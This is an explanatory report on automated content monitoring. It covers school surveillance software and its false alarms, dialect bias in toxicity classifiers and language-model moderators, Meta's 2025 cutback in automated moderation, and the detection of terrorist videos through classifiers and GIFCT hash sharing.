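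In Polk County, about one alert in seven led to a case under the Baker Act, a Florida law that lets authorities force someone to have a mental health examination if they seem to be a danger to themselves or others. Some of these alerts may still have been false alarms, because the authorities invoke the law on suspicion and the examination may find no danger. The share may also be unusually high, because the county's safety programme may have received only the most serious alerts. Polk County has more than 100,000 students, and the programme received roughly one alert a year for every 800 of them, whereas in Vancouver one student in ten was the subject of an alert in a single year.

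Some school staff don't see false alarms as much of a problem. Chele Pierce, a counsellor in Vancouver, said that an alert let her meet a student she might not have met before. This is a fair defence of talking to a student, but a much weaker defence of examining one involuntarily. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, told Lurye that a very high number of children remember the examination as traumatic and damaging.

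None of these districts has a figure for missed cases, but the monitoring has some obvious gaps. The Vancouver counsellor said that students find a workaround once they know the software is flagging them. When students in Lawrence sued over the monitoring, the district argued that they had been free to use Microsoft 365, which it supplied without Gaggle. If so, a student who wanted to hide a suicide plan could have used Microsoft 365 to avoid the monitoring, while Torkzaban, who was editing an essay, had no reason to do so.

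Even a correct alert helps only if adults act on it. In 2024 Nex Benedict, a nonbinary teenager at Owasso High School, died by suicide after persistent bullying by classmates. A federal investigation later found that the district had responded with "deliberate indifference" to some families' reports of sexual harassment. More alerts from software would not have made officials take those reports seriously.

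### The arrest of a thirteen-year-old in Tennessee

In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl at Fairview Middle School, near Nashville, was chatting with friends through her school email account. They teased her about her tanned skin and called her Mexican, though she isn't. When one of them asked what she was doing on Thursday, she wrote, "On Thursday we kill all the Mexico's." Her message triggered an alert from Gaggle, which monitored the school's accounts, and police arrested her before the morning was over.

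According to the lawsuit her parents later filed, staff at a juvenile detention centre strip-searched her and made her shower with a camera trained on her. *Parents sue Tennessee governor and school district*, by Simonson and Riess, reports that staff also questioned her about sex, abortion and suicidal thoughts. She spent the night in a cell, and her parents could not speak to her until the next day. The school suspended her, and a court put her under house arrest for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and ordered a psychological evaluation.

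The message contains a violent verb, a target and a day of the week, so it would be reasonable for a classifier to flag it when processing it alone. The earlier messages showed that it was a joke. The Instagram study by Qadir and colleagues found that such context helps a model distinguish exaggeration from a real disclosure, and people who read the whole chat could also have recognized the joke.

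But Tennessee law discouraged them from using their judgment, because a zero-tolerance law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. The school board argued that officials had to suspend the girl and call the police whether or not the threat was serious. On that reading, human review cannot remove false alarms, because officials must report every apparent threat, however unlikely it is to be real.

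In November 2024 a federal judge, Aleta Trauger, refused to dismiss the whole case. She found it plausible that the suspension had violated the girl's right to due process, and wrote that the board's reading of the law "leads to absurdity", as ProPublica reports. She thought the implausibility of a threat should count in assessing it, and asked what the school would have done if the girl had threatened to fly to the moon and shoot people with a space laser. The suit was still pending in January 2025.

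The girl's mother, Lesley Mathis, blamed "stupid technology" that picks out words and ignores context. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school had not used Gaggle as intended and that he wished it had treated the message as a "teachable moment". Both have a point. The same lawsuit also concerns a 14-year-old boy who spent four days in custody that month after a fellow student accused him of threatening to shoot up their school, which he denied. His case began without any software, so the law can lead to such arrests even without monitoring. But monitoring exposes many more conversations to that law, including private jokes that adults might otherwise never have seen.

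Monitoring by social media companies can also lead to a student's arrest. Shahar Pasch, a Florida lawyer, told Lurye about a girl who joked about school shootings in a private Snapchat story. Snapchat's software detected the comment, the company told the FBI, and police arrested her at school within hours.

### Whether monitoring saves lives

The case for monitoring rests mainly on the experience of school staff. Lawrence officials say Gaggle detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. The counsellor in Vancouver called it "good for catching suicide and self-harm" and said families often had no idea their child was struggling. In the Highline district near Seattle, a middle school student who may have been a victim of trafficking wrote messages knowing that a staff member would read them. Susan Enfield, the former superintendent, described this as the student's way of asking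 for help.

These accounts deserve some weight because counsellors meet the students and can often tell whether an alert led them to a child in serious trouble. But like Tree Hole Rescue's volunteers, they can't know whether the child would have died without the alert.

Gaggle claimed to have saved 5,790 students' lives between 2018 and 2023, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that opposes this kind of monitoring. The EFF objects that Gaggle designed the measure itself and keeps the workings of its software secret. The number is also implausible. Fewer than 3,000 Americans aged 10 to 19 die by suicide in a typical year. At that rate, roughly 400 in a group of six million would die each year, but Gaggle's claim works out at about 1,000 lives saved a year. Most of the students it counted would probably have survived anyway, though some may well have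 been in real danger.

For a 2023 study of software that monitors students for suicide risk, RAND, an American research institute, interviewed school staff, parents, advocates and others. RAND found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. Its report, republished in RAND's journal as *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2024), noted that people understood little about how schools use these programs and how they help or harm students. According to K-12 Dive, the report concluded that monitoring could be one useful way to prevent suicide, although interviewees worried about data security, weak oversight and the lack of research on accuracy.

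As of March 2025, Bryan and Lurye had found no independent research showing that the software measurably reduces suicide or violence. A single district has too few suicides to settle the question from its own records. Vancouver, with about 22,000 students, would expect at most one or two a year, and a fall from two to one could easily be chance. A better test would be to introduce the software in many districts in random order and compare suicide attempts treated in hospital, which are much more common than deaths. Using schools that have not yet bought the software would avoid taking it away from anyone.

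Such a trial should also compare monitoring with other uses of the money. Vancouver's contract cost $328,036 for three school years, about the cost of employing one more counsellor. Benjamin Boudreaux, one of the RAND researchers, pointed out that extra alerts won't improve suicide prevention if a school has too few counsellors to respond to them. Another counsellor would also be available to students who never write anything a classifier can detect.

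### Outed students and exposed records

The Vancouver investigation resulted from a security failure. When reporters asked for records of what Gaggle had flagged, the district accidentally gave them links to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents. The documents had no password protection, so anyone with a link could have read what students had written about depression, abuse, eating disorders and unrequited love. Gaggle now requires a login after 72 hours. It leaves the links open until then so that emergency contacts, who often get alerts late at night on their phones, can respond quickly.

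In at least six of the exposed documents, students had written that they were gay or transgender or were struggling with gender dysphoria, so the alerts may have outed them to school officials. LGBTQ students have higher rates of depression and suicidal thoughts than their classmates, and many look for support online, so both the benefits of good detection and the harms of careless detection are greater for them. *Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide* (Paige, Boudreaux and Ayer, 2024), an essay published by TIME, says many parents don't know the software exists. It cites reports that such software disproportionately flags LGBTQ students' searches, and notes that outsiders can't check for bias while companies conceal how they generate alerts.

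An alert can out a student even if it is correct. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that a Gaggle alert about self-harm had outed a student as LGBTQ to an unsupportive family. Another student disclosed something private in an assignment about mental health after a teacher who didn't know about Gaggle promised confidentiality. Most Durham staff surveyed during the trial found the software helpful, but the board decided that the benefits did not justify the risk of outing students or damaging their trust in adults, and voted in 2023 to stop using it.

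That loss of trust can also lead to missed cases. After Zoe Reiland, a student in Owasso, learned about Gaggle, she stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her period. "I was too scared to be curious," she said. The district had refused her father's request to let her use her own computer. This is one student's account, but a student who avoids looking up menstruation would presumably avoid looking up suicidal thoughts too. Students without another computer can't switch devices, so schools may monitor more of what poorer students do online (Education Week, 2021).

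Patterson replies that a school laptop is the wrong place for unlimited self-exploration, and that people will hold the school liable if a student uses one to make a threat. Schools do have a duty to supervise their equipment, but they can do that without having a company read a teenager's diary at midnight. A district could limit the scanning to school hours or to explicit threats.

### The students' lawsuit in Lawrence

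Nine current and former students, several of whom had worked on school newspapers, sued the Lawrence school district in August 2025. They argue that Gaggle violated the First Amendment, which protects speech, and the Fourth, which prohibits unreasonable searches. FindLaw reports that they also rely on a Kansas law protecting student publications.

They argue that the district violated the Fourth Amendment by searching everyone's files without suspecting anyone of wrongdoing. In New Jersey v. T.L.O. (1985), the Supreme Court held that school officials don't need a warrant to search a student but generally need reasonable grounds for suspicion. Vernonia School District v. Acton (1995) helps the district more, because the Court allowed a school to test student athletes for drugs without suspecting them individually. Neither case involved software that scans everything a student writes, both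 at home and at school.

The district replies that students had no reasonable expectation of privacy on platforms the school owns, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district acknowledges quiet switch from Gaggle in court documents*. It adds that the federal Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000 permitted the monitoring and perhaps required it. The district's argument about privacy is stronger for a shared school document than for a private message sent from home.

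The students say that Gaggle removed drafts of articles, emails and schoolwork. Monitoring also threatens the confidentiality of student journalists' sources. *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026) reports that administrators agreed in 2024 to exempt these journalists, but the lawsuit alleges that the exemption never took effect. The district says that Gaggle only quarantined files temporarily, and that the flagged material was not protected speech because it could involve obscenity, threats or crimes. That defence is weaker because an essay that mentions mental health is neither obscene nor a threat, and because the district's own records show that officials judged almost two-thirds of the alerts to be nonissues.

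The district's contract with Gaggle ended in the summer of 2025, and the district asked the court to dismiss part of the case, arguing that it had stopped using the software. It had switched to a similar product, ManagedMethods, without a public announcement or a school board vote. In April 2026 Judge Kathryn Vratil ruled that the switch did not end the dispute because the district had not otherwise "ceased or altered their challenged behavior", as The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs* reports.

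Vratil also removed the school board and two administrators as defendants and dismissed graduates' requests for an order against the monitoring because it no longer affects them, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge finds Lawrence school district violated open records law*. The speech and search claims against the district continue.

The students have already won a separate dispute about public records. Student journalists had asked for documents about the change of software, and the district took months to answer them properly. Vratil found that the district had not acted in good faith, and in the summer of 2026 she ordered it to pay more than $113,000 of the students' legal fees. She has not yet decided whether the monitoring itself is constitutional. The court has scheduled a jury trial for 4 January 2027 and expects it to last eight to ten days, as Lawrence Journal-World's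 *Federal judge orders Lawrence school district to pay attorney fees to students* reports.

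## Harassment filters and the dialects they misread

The message that led to the Tennessee girl's arrest looked like a threat only to people and software outside the conversation. Harassment filters make the same kind of mistake, and it harms some groups far more than others because a word that is an insult in one community can be a friendly greeting in another. The best-studied example is Perspective API, a free service that Google's Jigsaw unit launched in 2017 to score comments for "toxicity".

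### How Perspective scores a comment

Jigsaw collected ratings from crowd workers, who judged each comment without information about its author. A neural network learned which words and phrases tended to appear in comments the workers rated as toxic. When a website submits a new comment, Perspective returns a score from 0 to 1, and the website sets its own threshold for hiding the comment or sending it to a moderator.

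*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the service. It points out that Jigsaw's public definition of a toxic comment was stricter than the one its raters applied. The public definition required a comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion. Raters could mark a comment as toxic if it met either condition, so a rude joke between friends could count even if it was unlikely to make anyone leave.

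The score is also hard to interpret. A score of 0.9 doesn't mean that 90% of readers would object, or that the comment is especially severe. Jigsaw scaled the scores on a set of comments, half of which were toxic. Even if 0.9 meant a 90% probability of toxicity on that set, the base-rate correction described in the first section would lower it to about 8% on a website where one comment in 100 is toxic.

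The New York Times, Vox Media and OpenWeb all used Perspective in their comment systems, and by 2021 it was processing 500 million requests a day, according to Jigsaw (2021). Researchers used it to measure abuse on social media. AI developers used it to remove toxic text from language models' training data and to grade the finished models. A harmless comment with a high score could therefore disappear from a model's training data as well as from a website.

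According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close on 31 December 2026 because AI has advanced and there is less demand for a standalone tool of this kind.

### False alarms on African American English

African American English is a dialect that many Black Americans, and some other people, speak. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%. Speakers of the dialect understand both sentences as harmless.

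For their main test, Sap and colleagues trained classifiers on two widely used sets of tweets labelled by crowd workers. One had about 25,000 tweets, labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. The other had about 100,000, labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. They used another program to estimate each tweet's dialect from its words.

| Training data | False alarm | African American English | White-aligned English |
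|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tweets | Wrongly classified as offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 100,000 tweets | Wrongly classified as abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

Overall accuracy did not reveal this problem. On the smaller set, the classifier correctly labeled 94.3% of the tweets in African American English, compared with 87.5% of those in white-aligned English. The 94.3% accuracy is consistent with the dialect's false-alarm rate only if crowd workers had marked at least 87% of its test tweets as offensive. A classifier that flagged almost everything in the dialect would then nearly always agree with them.

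The opposite error was more common for white-aligned tweets. Among tweets in the larger set that crowd workers had marked as abusive, hateful or spam, the classifier labelled 30.5% of the white-aligned ones as harmless, compared with 4.2% of those in African American English.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained word-weight models on five sets of labelled tweets and ran them on millions of other tweets by users who wrote mostly in a Black-aligned or a white-aligned dialect. The model trained on one set classified 17% of tweets from the Black-aligned group as offensive, compared with 6.5% from the white-aligned group. The model trained on another set classified 18% of tweets from the Black-aligned group as abusive, compared with 8% from the white-aligned group.

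These are rates of flagging, not of false alarms, because nobody had labelled the tweets. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that real differences between the groups could explain some of the gap. To reduce this problem, they compared only tweets that contained the same word. Most of the gaps shrank, and a few reversed. Among tweets with a form of the n-word that many Black Americans use casually, one model classified 58% of the Black-aligned tweets as hate speech and 65% of the white-aligned ones. Differences in how often each group used certain words therefore explained part of the original gap, but in most cases some of it remained.

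The evidence on Perspective itself is more mixed. Sap and colleagues found correlations of 0.31 and 0.45 between its scores and African American English in the two labelled sets, but only 0.06 in a random sample of 100,000 tweets. The labelled sets contain an unusual amount of swearing and slurs, so they probably exaggerate how often the bias would affect an ordinary comment.

### How the bias gets into the ratings

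The misreading starts with how researchers choose tweets. Abuse is rare, so they often search for it with lists of hateful terms. Some of those terms are common in African American English, so the search also collects many friendly conversations in the dialect. Crowd workers then see each tweet out of context. If they don't know who wrote it or to whom, they may well mistake a reclaimed slur (one that its former targets now use among themselves) for an attack.

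The classifier learns from these labels. In the larger dataset that Sap and colleagues used, the two words that counted most strongly towards "hateful" were forms of the n-word associated with African American English. A simple model would flag almost any tweet containing them. Nearly all the correlations between dialect and toxicity labels remained when the researchers removed the tweets containing each word in turn, so the problem isn't confined to one word.

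*Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports that raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate posts in African American English as more racist. The raters' race made no difference to their ratings of these posts, so hiring a more diverse group of raters may not be enough to prevent this bias.

Sap and colleagues asked crowd workers about 1,351 tweets to test whether more information would help. Without any note about the author, workers answered "yes" 42.5% of the time when asked if a tweet in African American English could offend anyone. This fell to 33.1% when a note gave the tweet's dialect and to 30.1% when it gave the author's likely race. But the instructions also told workers that certain words are harmless in the dialect, so some may have followed that hint. The researchers point out that some may also have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

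Another approach is to change how the classifier is trained. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) used adversarial training, in which one part of the system is trained to predict a tweet's dialect from the classifier's internal representation, and the classifier is trained to make that prediction harder. This substantially reduced false alarms on African American English with little loss of overall performance. However, performance was still measured against labels from the same kind of biased dataset, so a classifier that stopped copying the bias would score lower.

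### Whether large language models do better

Perspective's closure won't remove its influence, because developers have trained other models on the comments Jigsaw released. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested one such model, toxic-bert, and found that it scored African American English as 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English on average. Large language models are a newer kind of model, trained on far more text, including many conversations within the communities concerned, so one might expect them to understand reclaimed words better.

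In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested this with 300 posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community judged each post, and a majority found the slur reclaimed in about 59% of the posts. The researchers compared these judgments with those of Perspective, four general language models and four systems built for moderation.

Agreement was poor, with Cohen's kappa ranging from −0.10 to 0.30 across the systems, where 0 is chance agreement. For the n-word, kappa was below zero for nearly all of them. Labeling every post as reclaimed would have been right 59% of the time, and only two systems did better, both with extra definitions in their prompts. The moderation model WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful, though its developers designed it to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts.

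The test was somewhat unfair to the models. The community members were told to assume that the author belonged to the group, but the basic prompt seems to have given the models no such context. The general models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, also date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use helped some models and made others worse. Google's ShieldGemma improved most, after the researchers specified in its policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. Its average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Some of the improvement therefore came from making the system more lenient in general, which can let real abuse through.

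Bias can also enter a language model before anyone uses it for moderation. Developers often train these models with a reward model, which scores possible answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models matched human preferences 4% less well on average for texts in African American English, and often gave those texts lower scores.

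In other languages, filters also miss abuse. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested how well five open systems, two of them current multilingual models, separated harmful messages from harmless ones with similar wording in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 system-language pairs, the system did worse than an individual native speaker. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, which widened the gap between languages.

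### Two meanings of equal treatment

Suppose two groups each write 10,000 posts, of which 200 are abusive. A platform applies the same threshold to both groups and catches 80% of the abusive posts in each. But group B's dialect raises the scores of its harmless posts, so 10% of them exceed the threshold, compared with 2% of group A's.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive posts caught | 160 | 160 |
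| Abusive posts missed | 40 | 40 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 196 | 980 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 45% | 14% |

The groups behave equally well and face the same rule, yet harmless posts by group B are five times as likely to be flagged. The platform could raise the threshold for group B until its false alarm rate fell to 2%, the same as group A's. If that reduced the share of abuse caught from 80% to 50%, the platform would miss 100 abusive posts in group B instead of 40, and many of the people those posts target may also belong to group B. The platform would also have to guess each author's dialect, which amounts to profiling users by race. A classifier that classifies posts in the dialect accurately is a much better solution than a second threshold.

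In this example, the platform is unfair to group B by two standards. The first, equal error rates, requires that harmless posts from either group be equally likely to trigger a false alarm, and that abusive posts from either group be equally likely to be missed. The second, equal predictive value, requires that an alert be equally likely to be correct for either group. A platform can meet both standards when abuse is equally common in both groups.

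When the share of abusive posts differs between groups, the standards of equal error rates and equal predictive values conflict. Suppose the platform fixes the dialect problem, and its classifier now catches 80% of abusive posts and flags 2% of harmless ones in every group. A third group, C, also writes 10,000 posts, but 1,000 of them are abusive. The classifier correctly flags 800 posts from group C and wrongly flags 180, so 82% of the alerts for group C are correct, compared with 45% for group A.

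To bring group C's figure down to 45% while still catching 800 abusive posts, the platform would have to flag 980 harmless ones. That is 10.9% of the group's harmless posts, so the predictive values would be equal but the false-alarm rates would not. The general reason is clear if Bayes' theorem is written in terms of odds:

correct alerts / false alarms = (sensitivity / false-alarm rate) × (abusive posts / harmless posts)

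If a classifier has the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate for two groups, the first ratio on the right is the same for both. The second ratio depends on how common abuse is in each group. If abuse is more common in one group, the share of alerts that are correct must be higher for that group too, unless the classifier never raises a false alarm or never catches any abuse.

For removing posts, equal false-alarm rates seem the better standard. Moderators care more about how far they can trust an alert, but people who write harmless posts care about the chance of losing one, and they have a good complaint if that chance is higher because others in their group are abusive.

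The conflict doesn't excuse the gaps that Sap and colleagues found. Critics dispute the labels themselves. If raters mark friendly tweets as abusive, they inflate the dialect's apparent rate of abuse. An operator who argued that abuse is more common in one dialect would be relying on those same labels as evidence.

### Meta's retreat from scanning for every violation

In January 2025, Meta decided to accept more missed violations in exchange for fewer false alarms. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that automated scanning for every kind of violation had led to "too many mistakes and too much content being censored", according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. Meta's software would focus on illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud, and the company would rely more on user reports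 before acting on less severe ones. It continued to proactively hide bullying from teenagers.

Reported posts are much more likely to be abusive than random ones, so a filter that checks only reported posts works with a higher base rate, and a larger share of its alerts are correct. But somebody, often the victim, has to see the abuse first and report it.

In December 2024 Meta was removing millions of items a day, and it estimated that up to a fifth of those removals were mistakes. The table combines Meta's later figures, including those in *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) and *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Prevalence is the estimated share of content views that go to violating posts.

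| Period | Mistaken removals | Prevalence of bullying and harassment |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Down by half in the United States | Facebook: up from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% |
| Spring 2025 | Down by more than 75% in the United States, on a weekly basis | No notable change |
| Summer 2025 | About one in ten removals worldwide | Up on Facebook |
| Late 2025 | Similar, apart from a bug that briefly more than doubled false alarms | No notable change |
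| First half of 2026 | About 9% of removals on Facebook and 8% on Instagram | No notable change |

Meta attributed the first rise in harassment to a spike in March 2025, and the second largely to changes in how it trained reviewers, which affected how they labelled the samples. Both explanations are possible, but outsiders can't check them.

SMEX, a digital rights group based in Beirut, argues that Meta made fewer mistakes partly because it was looking for fewer violations. A company that removes half as many posts with the same accuracy will also halve its mistakes. According to EMARKETER, Meta acted on 5.1 million pieces of bullying and harassment in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.9 million. Meta also switched off error-prone systems and raised its thresholds, so its accuracy probably improved too, but it hasn't published figures that would separate the two effects.

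The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group critical of Meta, studied nearly eight million Facebook comments directed at members of Congress. It found that after Meta reduced content moderation, bullying and harassment rose from 15,700 comments to 39,900, and targeted hate from 6,900 to more than 30,000, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase during 2025, as The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reports.

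Both could be right, since abuse of politicians can rise sharply without much effect on an average across all of Facebook. The study can't show how much of the increase Meta caused, because Donald Trump also returned to the presidency in January 2025, and political anger might have risen anyway. But Meta's average is weak evidence that harassment stayed flat. Meta's *Bullying and Harassment* explains that the prevalence figure counts only harassment that reviewers can recognise without a deeper understanding of the context. A cruel reference that only the victim and a few classmates would understand would not count.

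Meta's figures also can't show whether the change benefited speakers of African American English. To estimate how many removals are correct, reviewers label a sample of removed posts, and a third person decides if two disagree (Meta's *Precision*, 2025). If they all misread a reclaimed word, they count a mistaken removal as correct. Meta publishes a single figure for each platform, with no breakdown by dialect.

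Meta is moving enforcement to large language models and has begun using AI to help measure prevalence. If the AI that measures harassment makes the same mistakes as the AI that removes it, those mistakes won't show up in Meta's reports. Researchers had this problem with Perspective when they trained models on its scores and then used Perspective to evaluate those models. Meta could guard against it by having people from the affected communities label a sample of posts without seeing the AI's decisions, and by publishing the error rates for each dialect and language.

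## Detecting terrorist propaganda: the British video classifier and shared databases of known files

When Meta cut back its automated scanning in 2025, it kept scanning for terrorist content. Such content seems easier to detect than harassment because groups such as Islamic State have a recognisable style and their supporters repeatedly upload the same files. Platforms search for it with classifiers, which estimate whether a new video resembles known propaganda, and with hash matching, which checks whether an upload is a copy of a file already identified as propaganda. Both methods examine only the file, but a supporter, a journalist or a witness to a war crime may upload the same one.

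### The Home Office classifier

In February 2018 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, announced a classifier to detect Islamic State propaganda videos. ASI Data Science, a London company now called Faculty, developed it with £600,000 from the ministry, according to Bracknell News' *ASI Data Science company behind Government's terror content blocking tool*. The classifier analyses a video's sound and pictures and estimates the probability that it is propaganda. The Home Office's *New technology revealed to help fight terrorist content online* states that the developers trained the classifier on more than 1,000 Islamic State videos and it detected 94% of the group's propaganda "with 99.995% accuracy".

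Faculty's *Flagging extremist content online* (2018) gives 94% as the classifier's sensitivity and 99.995% as its specificity, so "accuracy" is the wrong word for the second figure. The classifier wrongly flags 0.005% of ordinary videos, or 50 in a million. The share of alerts that are correct depends on how many Islamic State videos there are to find.

| Islamic State videos per million uploads | Correct alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts that are correct |
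|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94 | 50 | 65% |
| 53 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 10 | 9.4 | 50 | 16% |
| 1 | 0.94 | 50 | 1.8% |

These error rates are very good. The classifier is 18,800 times as likely to flag an Islamic State video as an ordinary one, compared with 90 times for the first classifier on the imaginary platform. But if only one in a million uploads to a site were an Islamic State video, nearly all the classifier's alerts would be wrong.

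Faculty set a high threshold because even a small percentage of false alarms could "overwhelm and discredit the system". It calculated that a site with five million uploads a day would get 250 false alarms daily, which it thought a single analyst could check. In an eight-hour shift, the analyst would have just under two minutes per video. If 100 uploads per million came from Islamic State, the analyst would also receive 470 correct alerts a day and have about 40 seconds for each video.

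The Home Office said platforms could build the classifier into their upload process and stop most of the propaganda before it reached the internet. If a platform blocked videos without waiting for the analyst, it would block 250 lawful videos a day, one for each false alarm.

### What the test leaves uncertain

Faculty tested the classifier on about 100,000 files that it had not used for training. If nearly all of them were ordinary videos, a false-alarm rate of 0.005% means about five errors. So few errors leave the true rate uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 16 to 117 false alarms per million. If 100 in every million videos were terrorist propaganda, the share of correct alerts could be from about 45% to 85%. Faculty also seems to have chosen the threshold after seeing results on these same files, which tends to make the published figures slightly too good.

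Faculty withheld the inner workings of the classifier, and neither it nor the Home Office said how many of the test files were Islamic State videos or what the others showed. The missing information about the test files matters more, because a random sample of uploads consists mostly of music, games and family videos, which are easy to distinguish from propaganda. News reports containing Islamic State footage, recordings of the group's victims, and unrelated religious chants are much harder to distinguish. If 100 uploads per million were of these harder kinds and the classifier flagged half of them, they alone would double the number of false alarms.

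The result also doesn't extend to other groups. In the years before the test, Islamic State ran media offices that produced videos with consistent logos, music and editing. A far-right attacker may post a written manifesto, a meme or shaky helmet-camera footage, none of which looks or sounds like those videos. The 94% figure reflects Islamic State's output at one time and could fall if the group changed its style. Macdonald, Mattheis and Wells argue more generally in *Using AI to monitor the internet for terror content is inescapable* that training data dates quickly as terrorists adopt new terms and respond to new events.

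### Recognising a file that somebody has seen before

Hash matching avoids some of these problems because it doesn't involve judging what a new video means. A program reduces each known file to a string of digits, called a hash, and stores the hash in a database. When someone uploads a file, the platform computes its hash in the same way and checks whether it is in the database.

A cryptographic hash matches only exact copies. Changing one pixel changes about half of the hash's binary digits, so two different files practically never match by accident. But anyone can evade such a system by cropping a video or adding a logo, and many platforms compress uploads, which changes the hash even when no one is trying to evade detection.

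Similar images have similar perceptual hashes. PDQ, an image-hashing program that Facebook released in 2019, converts a picture to greyscale, shrinks it and describes its broad pattern of light and dark with 256 numbers. It then makes the hash by recording a 1 for each number above the median and a 0 for the rest. To compare two pictures, the program counts the positions at which their hashes differ. Unrelated pictures differ at about 128 positions on average, and Facebook suggested treating pictures as a match if they differ at 31 or fewer.

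Raising that threshold catches more altered copies but also produces more matches between different pictures with a similar layout. Macdonald and colleagues also warn of a privacy risk, because someone could try to recreate an image from its perceptual hash.

Even a perfect match identifies only the file, not why someone posted it. If a broadcaster shows 20 seconds of an execution video to condemn the killing, those frames may still match. A database of known files also can't detect live footage of a new attack.

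### Who controls the shared database

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017, partly to share hashes. By November 2026 it had 44 member companies, according to GIFCT (2026). Twitter, by then called X, left in 2025. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) reports that its shared database held about 2.4 million hashes, representing some 329,000 distinct images, 79,000 videos and 200 text items. The database has several hashes per item because altered copies need their own.

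A member that finds terrorist content on its own site can add the content's hash to the database if it meets GIFCT's criteria, and GIFCT can add hashes too. Other members can then look for matches. Sharing a hash does not automatically remove anything, and each company applies its own rules to the matches it finds. In GIFCT's illustration of the process, the second platform sends a match to human review, but members decide how much to review.

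The criteria originally covered only images and videos from groups on a United Nations sanctions list of al-Qaeda, Islamic State, and people and groups linked to them. GIFCT added attackers' own recordings in 2019, and later manifestos and branded propaganda documents. GIFCT now also labels content by what the content does. Among hashes with such a label, 76% are for glorifying terrorist acts, 16% for graphic violence, 6% for recruitment and instruction, and 2% for imminent threats. Glorification depends heavily on context, so a reviewer learns relatively little about a new post from a match in this largest category.

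Few people can check these decisions. Only GIFCT and companies that have signed its information-sharing agreement can access the database, and nobody can tell what a hash represents without the original file. About 2% of hashes had feedback from members at the end of 2025. The vast majority of this feedback agreed with the label, but companies may have chosen to comment on unusually clear cases. Members sometimes delete the original content when their retention period ends, after which they can no longer check whether the hash belonged in the database.

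A user whose video is taken down has to appeal to the platform that removed it. GIFCT requires its members to accept appeals, but a successful appeal doesn't oblige other companies to restore the same video. The company that added the hash may remove it after a review or a comment from another member. GIFCT (2022) also describes procedures for dealing with inaccuracies, but a user is unlikely to report one without knowing that a shared hash caused the removal.

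A GIFCT working group later examined the criteria with START, an American research centre on terrorism, and proposed ways to make the database more transparent and accurate. According to its *Hash-Sharing Database Review*, GIFCT planned to adopt these proposals during 2025. GIFCT could go further by letting independent researchers inspect a random sample of hashes alongside the original files. They could then estimate the share of mistakes, which nobody can do from feedback on 2% of the database.

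### Why minutes matter after an attack

On 15 March 2019 a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack on Facebook Live. Facebook said fewer than 200 people watched the broadcast live. Its software didn't recognise the attack, partly because it had been trained on too few examples of such footage. The first user report arrived 29 minutes after the broadcast began and 12 minutes after it ended.

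Copies then spread much faster than people could review them. In the first 24 hours, Facebook removed 1.5 million copies, blocking 1.2 million of them during upload. The other 300,000 appeared on the site at least briefly. Users cropped the video, filmed it off screens and edited it in other ways, and Facebook counted more than 800 visually distinct versions. At the end of 2025, the shared database still contained 90,772 hashes with the Christchurch label.

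A later attack shows why one company can't solve this alone. In May 2022 a gunman killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Twitch cut off his livestream within two minutes of the first shots, but a copy on another site, Streamable, received more than three million views. The gunman had written that a clip of the Christchurch attack started his radicalisation. His account may not be reliable, but it suggests that such videos can do harm years after the attack they show.

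Hash matching suits these cases well because the video is already known, few people have a good reason to post it in full, and any missed copy can be copied again. After Christchurch, GIFCT created a procedure for quickly sharing hashes of attackers' recordings. It used the procedure for 13 attacks up to the end of 2025, and GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2026) describes another use in September 2026, after an attack in Rome. The procedure requires a formal decision by GIFCT's board, which reduces the risk of sharing the wrong material but takes time.

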